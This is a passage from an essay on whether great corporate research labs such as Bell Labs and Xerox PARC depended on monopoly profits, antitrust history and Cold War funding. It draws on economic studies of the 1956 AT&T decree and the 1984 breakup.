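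The claim probably comes from a garbled version of the Averch-Johnson effect. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, modelled a monopoly that seeks the highest profit it can get under a cap on its rate of return, then applied the model to the telephone and telegraph industry. Let R be revenue, L the labour and other inputs that the firm buys each year at price w, and K its capital. Raising capital costs the firm r per dollar, and the regulator permits a return of s, which is a little more than r. When the cap binds, R − wL = sK, so the profit left after paying for capital is

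R − wL − rK = (s − r)K.

K is the only quantity on the right that the firm can change, so a telephone company has a reason to use more capital, such as switches, than the cheapest method of production would need. In the full solution, the firm treats capital as if it cost r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ), which is less than its true cost r. Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the cap restricts the firm. But the firm still weighs labour at its true price w, and physicists' salaries are part of L, so the model gives the company no reason to hire too many physicists.

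The lab's work could raise profit indirectly. Western Electric could recover the cost of designing a product through the price it charged, and an operating company that bought the product as equipment added that price to its capital. So the popular claim is closer to the truth for development than for research. Research might also create new uses for capital, as it did with undersea cables, but it could just as well make a switch cheaper, which would reduce the capital on which AT&T earned its return.

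Delays in setting prices, however, slightly discouraged research. Until a regulator resets prices, extra research spending comes out of the company's profit, and the company keeps any savings. Pacific applied for an increase in February 1975 but did not receive new rates until December 1977, or the ruling on the license fee until June 1979. The formula made research cheap for AT&T but not lucrative, so the company still needed another reason to do it.

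### The fight over who should pay

The third column of the table is close to what happened in California. Humphrey argued that $154 million of the $218 million that Bell Labs billed for research and fundamental development in the year to April 1976 served Western Electric's products. Independent manufacturers had to recover their research costs through their prices, and he thought Western Electric should do the same. He pointed to paired projects, such as "Fundamental Development of Magnetic Devices", which telephone customers paid for, and "Development and Design of Magnetic Devices", which Western Electric paid for. People in the same departments worked on both.

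Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president who had made the first silicon transistor at Bell Labs, testified for the company that if the operating companies stopped paying for research, "much of it would probably not be done." Western Electric would not fund work so far from its products, and no single operating company could afford it. Kenneth McKay of Bell Labs gave the example of lasers for optical cables. Early lasers lasted about 10,000 hours on average, and the telephone network needed ones that lasted ten million. Basic researchers worked out how the crystals failed, and applied researchers used the finding to build a laser that lasted a million hours. McKay saw this as work on why lasers fail, done before anyone had designed a product.

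The California Public Utilities Commission found both sides partly right. Some projects clearly helped Western Electric compete. One, which cost about $7 million over two years, dealt mainly with Dimension, an office switchboard that competed with other manufacturers' products. Other projects were so basic that nobody could say whether the network or the products would gain more. The commission let Pacific charge customers for half of the basic and applied research. It had no power to stop Pacific from paying the full fee, so the other half came out of the profits of Pacific, which AT&T mostly owned.

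Tanenbaum had an obvious interest in predicting disaster, and AT&T's finances make his prediction doubtful. The company's net income in 1976 was about $3.8 billion. If every state had followed California, shareholders would have lost about $109 million a year before tax, or about 3% of that income. Even the full $218 million was less than 6%. AT&T could have afforded the research without the fee, although its income also came from a monopoly.

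MIT Technology Review called the charge a "research tax", which is a better description than rent. Customers paid it because they had no other telephone company to go to. The charge was half a cent in the dollar, a rate many firms with ordinary competitors could match for a year or two. They would find it hard to fund research as steadily, because their revenue can collapse and AT&T's seldom did.

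### Copier profits at Xerox

Xerox made its money from patented copiers, with no regulator to set its prices and no operating companies to send it a fee. Its patents covered xerography, a way of copying documents with static electricity and dry powder, and kept rivals from making anything as good as its 914 copier of 1959, which was a huge success. Xerox leased most of its machines and charged by the copy, so each one brought in money every month.

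Each extra dollar Xerox spent on research cost its shareholders a dollar before tax, because customers' bills did not rise automatically to cover it. PARC therefore depended on executives who believed that computers would change office work and had enough profit from copiers to act on that belief. Those executives could have changed their minds at any budget meeting, which was less of a danger at Bell Labs.

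In 1975 Xerox settled an antitrust case with the Federal Trade Commission by agreeing to license its patents to rivals. PARC had opened in 1970, so it had five years under full patent protection. The Alto, Ethernet and the first laser printer all date from those years, as the critics' argument would predict. But the lab stayed open, and Xerox launched the Star computer six years after the settlement. A company with thousands of leased machines does not lose its income as soon as it loses patent protection. Five years of rents may be enough to start a great lab if the parent company can keep it going afterwards.

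### Why a monopoly might want basic research

Discoveries spread to firms that did not pay for them. Suppose a discovery would cost $30 million to make and be worth $100 million to the telephone industry. A firm with a tenth of the market might gain only $10 million from it and would not pursue it, while a firm with nearly the whole market would gain enough to go ahead. This argument covers only the value within the firm's own market. Most of the transistor's value turned out to lie in computers and other products that AT&T did not sell.

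Data on more recent companies fit the general idea. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examined 800,000 publications by American public companies between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cited them. Companies did more research when their own inventions used it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Patents cited corporate science more often over the period, but rivals' citations grew faster than companies' citations of their own work. If a monopoly has few rivals in the fields where it does research, it has less to fear from publishing.

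A monopoly can also take its time, since nobody else will bring the product out first. It may also need public and political support. By 1951 the government was suing AT&T, and the company would have looked dangerous if it had kept the transistor to itself. PBS's history of the transistor describes this pressure as part of the background to AT&T's decision to share the technology before the case ended. Publishing good science was one way for a monopoly to show that the public got something in return. This reason applies only to a monopoly that the government might plausibly break up.

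The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the classic reason to expect the opposite. In 1962 he pointed out that a monopolist that invents a better product destroys its own sales of the old one. If the old product earns $100 million a year and the new one would earn $150 million, a newcomer that invents the new product gains $150 million a year, but the monopolist gains only $50 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer will do it.

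Arrow's argument is much weaker if someone else is about to invent the product anyway. The monopolist would then lose most of its $100 million by doing nothing, so it has nearly as much reason as the newcomer to invent the product first. The monopolies least likely to innovate should therefore be the ones that feel safest. This fits well with Reinhardt's claim that the great labs belonged to monopolies whose existence was threatened.

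For a telephone company, the old product was mostly equipment already in the ground or in the exchange. If the company writes off a switch over 20 years, it still has 60% of the cost to recover after eight. If a better switch becomes available then, the company can replace the old one and hope the regulator lets it recover the rest, or it can wait. This slows the use of inventions more than their creation. Basic research at Bell Labs didn't threaten AT&T's installed equipment, at least until someone turned the research into a product.

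### Riordan and Butler on the price of patience

Riordan and the historian Orville Butler disagreed about this brake in Physics Today in 2010. Riordan argued that stable money let Kelly back risky work that might not help AT&T's profits for decades, if ever. General Electric and IBM could take the same long view. Once AT&T had to compete after 1984, managers found it increasingly hard to defend research that would not pay off within several years.

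In his reply to Riordan, Butler accepted the point about money but gave figures for the delays that came with it. In the 1950s an AT&T product lasted about 20 years. People at the company told him and his co-author, Stephen Adams, that by 1996 competition had cut this to about six months, and sometimes to three.

These figures exaggerate the effect of competition alone. An electromechanical exchange from the 1950s is a very different product from 1990s electronics, and product lives were shrinking throughout the electronics industry as chips improved. It is still plausible that competition shortened product lives, given that AT&T had shelved Hickman's telephone recorder in the 1930s for fear of losing calls.

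Butler adds, however, that later innovations under competition were increasingly incremental, and that Lucent, which owned Bell Labs from 1996, could not afford research on the old scale. If he is right, the monopoly that let AT&T wait 20 years for research to pay off also let it make customers wait 20 years for the results.

### Market power across American industry

The cases so far are all famous ones, so they are subject to selection bias. Economists have recently studied much larger groups of companies, and these studies give the critics better evidence than the history of Bell Labs could.

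Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that in the 1920s and 1930s the companies likely to do research were large, close to the technological frontier and in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. They were especially likely to do it in sciences where American universities lagged. According to *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the technology think tank ITIF, an earlier version of the study found that firms in concentrated industries published 3.5 times more research than firms in competitive ones. In that version, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues argued that such firms published more because they could capture significant rents from research that would otherwise benefit everyone.

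Companies in concentrated industries differ from others in many ways, so such a comparison cannot establish that concentration was the cause. Mergers come closer to an experiment. *Factories of Ideas?* (Creanza, 2025) studies the merger wave of 1895 to 1904, the largest consolidation in American history. Among firms that were already innovating, consolidation led to six more patents and 0.6 more breakthroughs a year. This is good evidence that big business helped invention, but a merger increases a company's size as well as its power over prices. A bigger company can spread the cost of a lab over more sales even if it has competitors.

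*The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) covers the golden age itself, with data on American companies from 1945 to 1980. It uses several measures of research activity to sort the companies into Leaders, Absorbers and Followers by ensemble learning, which combines the results of multiple statistical models. Leaders did research at the scientific frontier and hoped for breakthrough inventions. Absorbers did research mainly to understand and use discoveries made elsewhere. Followers made incremental improvements with older science.

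Only a small fraction of the companies were Leaders. Compared with the rest, Leaders were more likely to be at the technological frontier, had greater market power and benefited from government procurement contracts. This pattern, drawn from a set of companies that includes many little-known ones, supports the criticism that AT&T and Xerox were unusual in their market power as well as their science.

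This does not settle the matter, because leading research went together with both market power and government contracts, which makes it hard to credit either one. Research may also have led to market power, rather than the reverse. Xerox had a monopoly because it had developed a remarkable invention, so a study could correctly find both research and market power there and still mistake which came first.

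Arora and colleagues attribute the decline of the Absorbers' labs to the new division of labour among universities, start-ups and large companies, so the loss of monopoly profits may have had little to do with it. Some of the central labs that closed after the 1960s were probably Absorbers that had copied the style of Bell Labs, and their closing would be weak evidence about what a Leader needs.

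### Great labs without a monopoly, and monopolies without a lab

The Natuurkundig Laboratorium, or NatLab, which the Dutch company Philips opened in Eindhoven in 1914, is the usual example of a great lab without a monopoly behind it. Philips sold radios, televisions and light bulbs against strong competitors, and no government guaranteed it a return. Researchers at NatLab invented the pentode, a vacuum tube that became standard in radios. Hendrik Casimir, one of the lab's directors, predicted in 1948 that two uncharged metal plates in a vacuum would attract each other. Philips later developed the compact disc with Sony.

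Philips did have some protection. From the mid-1920s until the Second World War, it belonged to the Phoebus cartel, in which the big light-bulb makers divided the world's markets. Profits from this arrangement helped fund NatLab's growth. But the lab did some of its best work after the cartel had gone, when Philips was competing in consumer electronics. A great corporate lab therefore doesn't need a monopoly, though it may still need a parent with a large and fairly safe income for a few decades, and monopolies are more likely than other companies to have that kind of income.

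ITIF's figure also supports the weaker claim, since firms in competitive industries published much less research than firms in concentrated ones but still published some.

The evidence that rents are not sufficient is stronger. American electric, gas and water companies were regulated monopolies like AT&T, and regulators set their prices by much the same formula, but none of them built anything like Bell Labs. The electric companies set up a joint research institute only in 1972, when Congress was considering whether to create a federal one and make them pay for it. Most foreign telephone monopolies did no comparable research either.

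The formula helps to explain this. If approved research leaves profit unchanged, a utility's managers have no financial reason to do it and no strong reason to refuse, so the easiest course is to do nothing. AT&T differed from the electric companies in at least two ways. It was big enough to spread the cost, so that even Pacific, which served most of California, paid only about 9% of the research bill. It also made its own equipment. Electric utilities bought their generators and transformers from General Electric and Westinghouse, and those companies, which had to sell to the utilities, did the research.

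## What antitrust action did to Bell Labs and to innovation

A fair judgment of AT&T's monopoly has to count both the inventions Bell Labs made and any that the monopoly kept other companies from making. Inventions that were never made are not on record, but economists have tried to estimate them using the two times the government changed AT&T's position, the 1956 decree and the 1984 breakup.

### Free patents in 1956

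Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) studied the first change in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. A 2017 draft by Watzinger and colleagues gives the history in more detail. The Justice Department sued in January 1949, hoping to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing manufacturers. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against this. In 1954 AT&T offered a milder remedy, licensing its patents at reasonable royalties.

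The decree of January 1956 went a little further. It made 7,820 existing patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, free to everyone except General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had licensing agreements with AT&T. It also barred AT&T from any business except telecommunications. Investors apparently thought the terms were lenient. AT&T's shares did about 11% better than expected in early 1954, when its managers were discussing a settlement with the Attorney General, and hardly reacted to the decree itself.

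A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on invention by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with patents from other companies that came out in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The effect of the decree is then

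(Bell citations after − Bell citations before) − (control citations after − control citations before).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general boom in electronics. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the decree. They did follow the same trend from 1949 to 1954, and companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell more often.

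Other companies built on Bell's patents more after the decree, but only outside telecommunications. In the 2017 draft, the patents received 17% more citations over five years than they would have otherwise. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their follow-on work by 32%, and large, established companies by only about 6%. Before the decree, AT&T had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's selling price, and less to companies that offered their own patents in exchange. Large companies could manage those terms, but small ones had little to trade and less bargaining power.

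The estimates changed between versions of the study. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, an earlier draft, put the rise in citations at 7%. The 2017 draft dates the start of the rise to 1955, when companies could already anticipate the decree, and values the extra patents at up to $5.7 billion. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published version, gives 1956 and $5.8 billion. The direction of the effect and the role of small firms are more certain than any one percentage.

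About 42% of the free patents were mainly useful in telephone and telegraph equipment, where the decree did not help as intended. AT&T's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a small firm with a free license had almost no customers, even with a better telephone. In 1959 a congressional subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" as an antitrust measure. But the decree had also freed the other 58% of the patents, which were mainly useful in industries where AT&T did not compete and could not keep anyone out.

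Bell Labs survived the loss of its patent royalties easily, because telephone customers paid for its research. It built on its own patents somewhat less than before and shifted its research toward telecommunications, the only business AT&T could now enter. That narrowing was a loss, but in the draft it is smaller than the gain elsewhere.

### Whether AT&T was generous

Defenders of the old monopoly sometimes point out that AT&T shared the transistor with the world, which it could do because it had no competitors to fear. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952, four years before the decree. Companies that paid a $25,000 advance on future royalties got the patents and a training course. More than 100 people from nearly 40 companies came to a nine-day symposium that April, and over 30 companies bought licenses. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit,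 took the course. Sony, then small and struggling, bought a license in 1953 and used it to make pocket radios.

*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) cites histories that usually attribute AT&T's low prices to the lawsuit, then three years old, because high prices would have drawn attention to the company's market power. Apart from the lawsuit, the paper mentions that some of the lab's engineers wanted other companies to work on the transistor because AT&T could then learn from them.

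AT&T behaved differently where sharing patents could hurt its own business. The 1949 complaint accused it of refusing to license patents to rivals or controlling those rivals by threatening patent suits. In 1934 federal investigators had found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using only 4,225 of them. With its monopoly, AT&T risked little revenue by sharing the transistor with makers of hearing aids and radios, since it sold neither. But without the lawsuit it would have had much less reason to share it, so the transistor is a poor example of how an unthreatened monopoly behaves.

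Nagler and colleagues estimate that the 1952 licensing raised citations to the transistor patents by about 135%, far more than the decree raised citations to Bell's other patents. Citations did not rise further in 1956, when the fee fell to zero. Access to a license, and perhaps the training, seems to have mattered more than the price. The estimate rests on only 72 patents, and no ordinary patent is a good match for the transistor patents. As a check, Nagler and colleagues compared citations to the same transistor patents from fields near to telecommunications and far from it, and again found an effect only in the distant fields. They could not tell whether the licensing led to inventions that nobody would otherwise have made or only made inventions happen sooner.

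### The 1984 breakup

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of using its control of local telephone lines to shut out rival equipment makers and long-distance companies. Under the settlement of January 1982, AT&T's local companies became seven independent regional ones, while AT&T kept Bell Labs, Western Electric and the long-distance business. The local companies could now buy equipment from anyone, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

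Because the breakup affected a whole industry, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) could not match individual patents this time. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, they instead used the patent office's narrow technology groups. They counted a group as telecommunications if Bell had received at least five patents in it between 1965 and 1974. They compared these 232 groups with 6,144 others from the same broader subclasses, before and after the settlement.

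Patenting in the two sets followed similar paths from 1970 until 1982. After that, patenting by American inventors in the telecommunications groups rose 19% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. This was about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors at the time. About half the increase came from companies that already held patents in the same subclass, and 37% came from companies or people with no earlier patents. Many of the companies that patented more had therefore already been working in the field, with little chance of selling to its largest customer.

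Courts and Congress were also changing patent law in the early 1980s, which could have made companies patent more without inventing more. Research spending is harder to explain this way. Among telecommunications companies outside the Bell System, it rose from about 4% of sales to about 6% in 1983, while comparable industries saw no such jump. Leaving out software and data patents, which were growing quickly anyway, reduces the 19% only to 16%. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found that patenting in oil technologies rose about 15% after the 1911 breakup of Standard Oil.

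Inventors also tried more approaches. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent rose about 7% relative to the control groups. In a shorter account for general readers, Schnitzer and Watzinger link this to products AT&T had been slow to sell. For example, Finns could buy a cell phone two years before Americans, though Bell Labs had developed much of the technology. The government also contributed to the delay by being slow to release radio frequencies for cell phones.

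Bell's own patenting fell. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared it with a weighted average of other companies' patent counts, choosing the weights that best matched Bell's record before 1982: 49% IBM, 40% Kodak and 11% General Electric. Bell's successor companies together filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this average, a gap equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. But they filed about 16 more important patents a year than a similar weighted average of companies, compared with Bell's earlier average of 42.5. Important patents are those in the top 10% for citations in their field and year.

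IBM is an awkward choice for half of the artificial Bell because the government dropped its suit to break up IBM on the day it announced the AT&T settlement. If IBM patented more once that threat was gone, the study overstates Bell's decline. The result for important patents is the stronger evidence that the breakup did not quickly ruin the lab's inventive work, because IBM makes up only 6.5% of that blend.

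### What patents leave out

A patent shows that someone disclosed a new, useful and non-obvious invention, but not whether anyone sold it or whether it was valuable. Citations are an imperfect way to separate important patents from trivial ones, because patent examiners add some of them. The studies reduce these problems by comparing similar patents or fields, so flaws common to both groups largely cancel out.

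Basic science is a bigger problem for patent measures, because much of it is never patented. Shannon's information theory, for example, was mathematics that Bell Labs published in a journal. If the lab had stopped such work in 1984 and moved the same people to product design, its patent count might well have risen. A rise in heavily cited patents could therefore mean either that the lab stayed excellent or that it gave up science for good engineering.

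Watzinger and Schnitzer offer some evidence for the more optimistic view of the breakup's effect on Bell Labs. They count four Nobel Prizes and three Turing Awards, the top prize in computer science, for work at Bell Labs between 1982 and 1990. They also quote a 1989 *Fortune* article that put AT&T's research and development budget at $2.7 billion in 1988, up from about $2 billion at the breakup. About 10% of the lab's budget still went to basic research, according to the article.

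This shows that basic science did not collapse in the 1980s, but it is weak evidence about the longer term. One of the four Nobel Prizes was for the fractional quantum Hall effect, discovered in 1982, before AT&T had given up anything. While it was still a monopoly, AT&T had hired many of the scientists who won prizes for later work, and it remained the dominant long-distance company after the breakup. The data end in 1990, and a lab can run for years with staff hired and equipment bought under earlier budgets, so damage to basic science might not show up until later.

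The study of the 1956 decree cannot settle the question either, because the decree did not affect AT&T's income from telephone customers. The study therefore cannot show what happens to basic research when that income is lost.

Suppose the breakup eventually deprived the country of one discovery on the scale of the transistor every 20 years. At 1,065 extra patents a year, competition would have produced about 21,300 in that time. Anyone who thinks the breakup was bad for innovation has to believe that the lost discovery was worth more than those patents. That is not absurd, given what the transistor led to, but they also have to assume that no university or other company would have made the discovery soon afterward.

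### From AT&T to Nokia

Bell Labs passed from Lucent to Alcatel-Lucent, which Nokia finished buying in 2016. Dick Slusher, a physicist who spent 41 years at the lab, told Physics Today that for the first 30 of them the test of a project was "Do good physics." Then the test became whether the work might help the company, and finally whether someone outside would pay for it. Slusher had left by 2008, so the first change came no later than 1997, around the time AT&T spun off Lucent or earlier. In 2008 the lab disbanded its materials science group. Former researchers thought basic physics there was dead, but the lab's vice president of research disagreed.

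Fierce Network's *Alcatel-Lucent CTO Weldon charts new path for Bell Labs* reported that Alcatel-Lucent planned to spend 85% of its 2015 research and development budget on internet networking and high-speed broadband. Marcus Weldon, who ran Bell Labs from 2013 to 2021, welcomed its acquisition by Nokia. He said in NJTechWeekly's *Weldon Says Bell Labs Acquisition by Nokia is Good for the Labs* that the two companies had found a structure that would preserve the integrity of the lab's research.

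In August 2026 Weldon criticized Nokia in a LinkedIn post. He estimated that Bell Labs' staff had fallen to nearly half of the 1,200 it had in his time, which he called "both shocking and unprecedented." He also objected that Nokia had dropped the title of president for the head of the lab and taken down panels honoring past presidents. He said a senior executive had claimed the lab had achieved nothing notable in 15 years. Nokia does not publish the lab's headcount, and according to The Mobile Network's *Nokia rejects criticism from former Bell Labs President* (2026), Weldon's figure is a guess based on what he saw on LinkedIn. He acknowledged that reorganization may account for part of the fall.

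Nokia replied that the lab "remains a deeply important part" of the company and was entering a new phase under Guru Parulkar, a former Intel executive who took over that summer. Nokia is merging the lab's two research divisions and will move its American headquarters from Murray Hill to a smaller building in New Brunswick, New Jersey, by 2028. It did not say how many people work at the lab. Even so, the claim about 15 empty years is hard to defend, because in that time the lab contributed to massive MIMO, which uses many antennas to serve many phones at once, and to the error-correcting codes in 5G networks.

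Weldon blames Nokia's management. Digi.no's *Eks-sjef for forskning i Nokia kritiserer selskapet* reports that he accused the company of a kind of business amnesia, because it undervalued its patents and forgot how many years an invention can take to become a product. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *After Bell Labs* gives an economic explanation instead. It argues that AT&T's huge, stable revenue paid for research that might not become a product for 15 years, and that nobody should expect the same from an equipment maker that faces competition and has annual sales of €19.9 billion.

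The economic explanation fits the long decline better. Three owners in a row, from different countries, narrowed the lab's work or cut it back, and it is unlikely that all three were simply bad at managing research. All three, however, sold equipment against strong competitors. The industry still has plenty of money for research. Huawei spent $27.5 billion on research and development in 2025, according to the same blog, which is more than Nokia's total sales. Competition evidently allows a lot of research and development, though probably not much that takes 15 years and also helps rivals.

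Management is a better explanation for the latest cuts. Fierce Network's *Nokia defends Bell Labs future after ex-chief blasts cuts* reports that Nokia's average workforce fell from 86,700 in 2023 to 78,000 in 2025, or about 10%. If Weldon's figure is even roughly right, the lab has shrunk much faster than the company, so Nokia chose to cut there. But his figure is a guess that covers a longer period, and he is defending his own record. Another possibility, less favorable to Weldon's side, is that Nokia's managers understand long-range research well and have concluded that most of its value would go to other companies, a calculation AT&T's managers rarely had to make.

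### Explaining the lab without defending the monopoly

The history of Bell Labs supports the critics' second premise, that the famous labs depended on monopoly rents, fairly well. The lab lost its breadth and most of its basic science after it lost the telephone monopoly's income, but the decline was slow enough that other changes in the industry could have contributed.

This does not mean that the monopoly was good for innovation, and critics who say that Bell Labs needed one need not want it back. People who do want it back, or who propose a new one like Noah Smith's "Energy Bell", have to account for the inventions that AT&T kept out of telecommunications, which both studies suggest were numerous.

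AT&T also did not need all of its market power to pay for research. The lab's research money came from a fee on telephone service, while rivals were shut out mainly because the operating companies bought from Western Electric. A regulator could in principle have kept the fee and opened the equipment market to everyone. The 1956 decree was a partial version of this, and Bell Labs flourished for decades after giving up its patents. But Western Electric was also the factory that Gertner considers the lab's greatest advantage, and it was useful partly because its customers were guaranteed. Opening the equipment market earlier would have helped outside inventors, but it might have made it harder for the lab to get its own inventions into use.

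## Cold War budgets and a labour market with few rivals

Telephone customers paid for most of what Bell Labs did, but the lab also worked for the American military. Critics count military budgets, and a job market that gave scientists few alternatives, among the things a new lab cannot have. The lack of such a condition is an obstacle to a founder only if the old labs needed it and nobody supplies it today. If investors now fund the kind of research the Pentagon used to fund, a founder has to ask different people for money, but the condition is gone only if nobody pays for such work any more.

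People can cite Bell Labs to show the importance of either military funding or private enterprise, as *What Made Bell Labs Great* in Invention & Technology points out, so it helps to look at who paid for which work.

### Military work at Bell Labs

In November 1943 Bell Labs showed army guests at Murray Hill an electrical system for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The Bell System later joined the Army and the Douglas Aircraft Company in building the Nike anti-aircraft missiles, according to Morven, a museum in Princeton. The lab also helped design the Distant Early Warning line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic.

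*ABM Research and Development at Bell Laboratories* (1975), Bell Labs' own history of its missile-defense work, begins in March 1955, when an Army colonel asked the lab to spend 18 months studying defenses against future air threats, including intercontinental missiles. The Army paid $1.65 million for the study. A year later it added $1.8 million to speed up work on the hardware.

In 1975 the government supplied $49.5 million of Bell Labs' $656.5 million income, or 7.5%, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit*. AT&T paid for all the physics research. The military share was probably larger in the 1950s and 1960s, because the missile program was near its end by 1975. The 1975 figure may also be too low, because the Army's main contract was with Western Electric, which left nearly all the research and development to Bell Labs. Some military money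 may therefore appear in the accounts as income from Western Electric.

Most of the military work was development. In *The Link Between Science and Invention*, Nelson (1962) counted about 500 people in research, 15% of the lab's scientists and engineers. The other 85% developed devices and systems for the telephone network or the military. A founder who copies only the research arm is therefore copying the part that relied least on military funding.

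The transistor is a partial exception. The Defense Department paid for about 25% of transistor research at Bell Labs during the 1950s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). That money came after the discovery of 1947, but the war had already helped. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) describes how metallurgists at the lab got better at purifying semiconductors and adding controlled impurities while making radar parts. Nelson found that the lab was adding measured impurities to silicon before the war, so the military seems to have sped up this work rather than started it.

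The government mattered more to the transistor as a buyer. According to the website History of Computer Communications, the government bought 38% of American semiconductor shipments in 1955, when they totalled $40 million, and 48% in 1960, when they totalled $542 million. According to the same site, the Air Force also paid Bell Labs to build TRADIC, the first computer to use transistors. AT&T already had a guaranteed customer in its own telephone companies, and the military was a nearly guaranteed customer for the firms that licensed the transistor from AT&T.

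Some other labs depended far more on defense money. Federal contracts paid for over half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s and about 35% in 1963. The National Research Council adds that the Cold War had little influence on telecommunications, where AT&T did most of the research and development for civilian purposes. The critics' premise about military budgets therefore fits IBM much better than Bell Labs, the lab they usually have in mind.

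American companies also did excellent science before the Cold War. Arora and colleagues studied the years from 1926 to 1940, when the federal government had little influence on corporate research. Irving Langmuir of General Electric and Clinton Davisson of Bell Labs won Nobel Prizes in that period.

### Where the defense money went

Defense spending reached $47 billion in 1961, half the federal budget and almost 10% of GDP, according to Macmillan's *National Defense Spending, 1940–1965*. Riordan credits the labs' golden age partly to ample military funding. Industry has since replaced the federal government as the main funder of American research and development. It now provides roughly three-quarters of the money and the government less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks. Companies spend most of their share on development, however.

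During the Cold War, a company that won a research race could often expect to get the production contract without competitive bidding. Arora and Belenzon call this guaranteed demand. A lab can still win a research contract, but it now has less reason to expect a sale to follow. Noncompetitive production contracts fell from nearly 60% of government contracts in 1980 to about 30% in the mid-1990s and have stayed near that level. The share of contracts going to companies that produce no science rose from about 5% to over 40%.

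Defense explains only part of what followed. The economist David Mowery argues that patent and antitrust policy also shaped how these technologies developed and spread, which is consistent with the evidence on the 1956 decree.

### ARPA and the staff of PARC

The Pentagon had paid to train many of the people who worked at Xerox's PARC. ARPA's computing office had a budget of $9 million in 1962 and $23 million in 1970. Its program managers knew the field firsthand and needed only two people's approval to start a project. They gave large, often multi-year grants to groups at a few universities such as MIT and Stanford, so graduate students could count on support until they finished their doctorates.

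The office also held conferences for these students, where many of them met. But it did little to help them continue the same work at other universities after they graduated. The National Research Council thinks this lack of support spread ARPA's methods more widely, because the graduates had to take them elsewhere.

Robert Taylor ran ARPA's computing office in the late 1960s. He recalled in *Interview of Bob Taylor* (Pelkey, 2010) that by early 1966 several ARPA-funded groups had built some of the first time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. When PARC opened in 1970, its director, George Pake, hired Taylor to help find researchers. The initial staff numbered perhaps fewer than 20, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future*. Nine came from the Berkeley Computer Corporation, a small company that Taylor had tried to persuade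 Xerox to buy.

Ideas also came to PARC from ARPA-funded research. Alan Kay, who led the work on the Alto's overlapping windows, had written an ARPA-supported thesis at the University of Utah about a personal computer. Douglas Engelbart's ARPA-funded Augmentation Research Center had demonstrated windows and its mouse in 1968. In *ARPA Does Windows*, Fong contrasts this history with Bill Gates's 1998 remark about the personal computer industry: "the amazing thing is all this happened without any government involvement."

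Fong's correction is well supported, and it is a problem for anyone who wants to copy PARC. Taylor ran his part of the lab much as he had run the ARPA office, by looking for the most talented people and letting them follow their own ideas. Some of the structure that people admire at PARC therefore came from a government agency, although Xerox funded the lab.

PARC also opened at a good time. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research that lacked a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operations." The law did not last long, but it made government funders look for quicker results. By 1975 Pentagon funding for mathematics and computer science was at its lowest in two decades.

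It is uncertain how much this squeeze helped Xerox recruit. ARPA's computing budget had more than doubled between 1962 and 1970. The agency's strongest turn toward applications came under George Heilmeier, who ran it from 1975 to 1977, after PARC had already built the Alto by 1973. There is good evidence that ARPA trained PARC's people, but only the timing suggests that it pushed them to leave.

### Where else a scientist could work

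Before the Second World War, an American scientist who wanted good equipment often had to join a company. Wallace Carothers, the inventor of nylon, left Harvard for DuPont because it offered more time for research and better facilities. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2019) describes his case and similar ones at General Electric. This study is longer than the 2023 article of the same title.

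In 1930 AT&T spent $23.2 million on research and development. The University of Chicago, one of the two biggest spenders on research among American universities, had spent about $2.6 million the year before, roughly a ninth as much. AT&T's figure includes development, so this comparison overstates the gap in research spending. Universities were also training very few people in the fields AT&T needed. No leading American university awarded more than two doctorates a year in electrical engineering until the 1930s.

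To test whether companies were filling a gap that universities had left, Arora and colleagues took 466 American companies that patented inventions between 1926 and 1940. For each field of science, they calculated the European share of all European and American papers from 1900 to 1920. They gave each company a score by weighting the fields by how much its patents relied on them. A high score meant the company needed science in which American universities were behind. AT&T scored near the top and the General Ice Cream Corporation near the bottom.

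Companies that scored one standard deviation higher published about twice as many scientific papers. The pattern held mainly in industries with little competition and among companies whose patents cited science. This suggests that a gap in university research was an opportunity only for companies advanced enough to use the science and safe enough from rivals to profit from it.

These are only associations, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. Europe may have led in some fields because those fields had the most left to discover, in which case companies might have entered them anyway. The result still deserves more weight than any one lab's story, because the sample includes 154 companies that had no lab and 265 that never published a paper.

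Weak universities better explain why companies opened labs than why the labs did well. Federal money for university research grew from about $420 million in the mid-1930s to more than $2 billion in 1960, both in 1982 dollars. Bell Labs flourished in the same years and hired the new PhDs, so by then good universities were helping it more than weak ones could have.

In most fields the gap has closed. According to Arora and colleagues, companies still do research where they have an advantage, such as specialized equipment or private data. AI is the obvious current example, since few universities can afford as much computing power as Google.

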